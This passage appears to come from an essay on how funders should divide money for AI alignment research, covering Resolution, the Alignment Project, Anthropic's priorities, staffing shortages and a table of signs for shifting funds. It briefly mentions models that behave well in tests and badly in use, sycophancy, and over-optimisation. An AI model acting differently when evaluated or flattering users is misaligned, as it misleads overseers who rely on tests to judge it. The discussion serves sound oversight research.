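Resolution, which launched in June 2026, argues that safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. It plans to pursue several theoretical and experimental approaches at once and share methods among them. It admits that it knows of none very likely to succeed alone. Its best argument for theory is that a proof, even a rough one, gives researchers a second way to reject bad ideas from AI systems. In the earlier example of 5,000 AI-written theories, the judges let through about 250 wrong ones along with the five right ones. A second, independent check with the same error rate would reduce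 the 250 to about 12, making the right ones much easier to find.

The Alignment Project is smaller and more varied. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that projects usually receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and that the company's money funds more of the projects reviewers had already approved. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists the fund's priorities, which range from theoretical fields such as information theory and cryptography to interpretability, benchmark design and experiments.

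The companies' priorities are harder to compare, because Leike and Hubinger describe Anthropic's research without giving budgets. Hubinger's recommendations include interpretability, model organisms, ways of supervising smarter systems, and a science of how training generalises. Leike reports that Anthropic spent much of 2025 on supervising tasks with no clear right answer and made little progress. Around November, its alignment managers said informally that they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI assistants.

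Alignment research may soon be limited more by a lack of people than by a lack of money. EA Funds is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund because it expects more money to arrive than existing organisations can use. Resolution reports a shortage of researchers experienced enough to found new groups, and concedes that its own hiring may worsen the shortage.

### Signs that should move money

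No fixed division of the money will suit every stage of a wait, so funders need to decide what would make them change it.

| Sign | Spend less on | Spend more on |
|---|---|---|
| Different tests of a behaviour rank models in the same order | New tests of it | A theory of it |
| A formula fits new models without new constants | Fitting more curves | Explaining the constants |
| Several theories fit all the known facts | Further theories | Experiments on which they disagree |
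| Fixes stop working on the next generation of models | Similar fixes | Finding the cause |
| Models behave well in tests and badly in use | Tests of behaviour | Instruments that look inside |
| A search finds an old theory that predicts new results | New theories of the same thing | Testing and using the old one |
| New grants go unspent for lack of staff | Larger grants | Training and recruitment |
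| People can no longer judge a model's work | Trial and error | Theory and new ways of supervising models |

Some of these signs are already visible. Different tests of sycophancy still rank the same models in different orders, so it is too early to stop work on measurement. The curve for over-optimisation has the same form in new settings, but its constants have to be fitted again each time, which is a reason to look for what determines them.

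The last sign in the table is the most urgent and the easiest to miss. Irving expects a "phase shift" when people can no longer tell whether a model's work is good, because models will then increasingly supply the feedback that trains their successors. Funders could watch for this shift by having someone plant errors in AI-written research and recording how many the reviewers catch. A fall from 80 of 100 errors caught in spring to 60 of 100 in autumn would be unlikely to be chance, but a fall from 16 of 20 to 12 of 20 could easily be. The test would probably still overestimate how well reviewers catch real errors, since errors that people know how to plant are likely to be easier to find than a capable model's own.

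Funders should also agree on the signs before they see the results, because an organisation that has spent years on one approach will usually find a reason to continue. They can write the signs into a grant as conditions. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million of the grant is certain and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's success in hiring and its need for computing. This protects the funder if Resolution cannot find enough researchers, but not if the researchers it hires produce theories that predict nothing.
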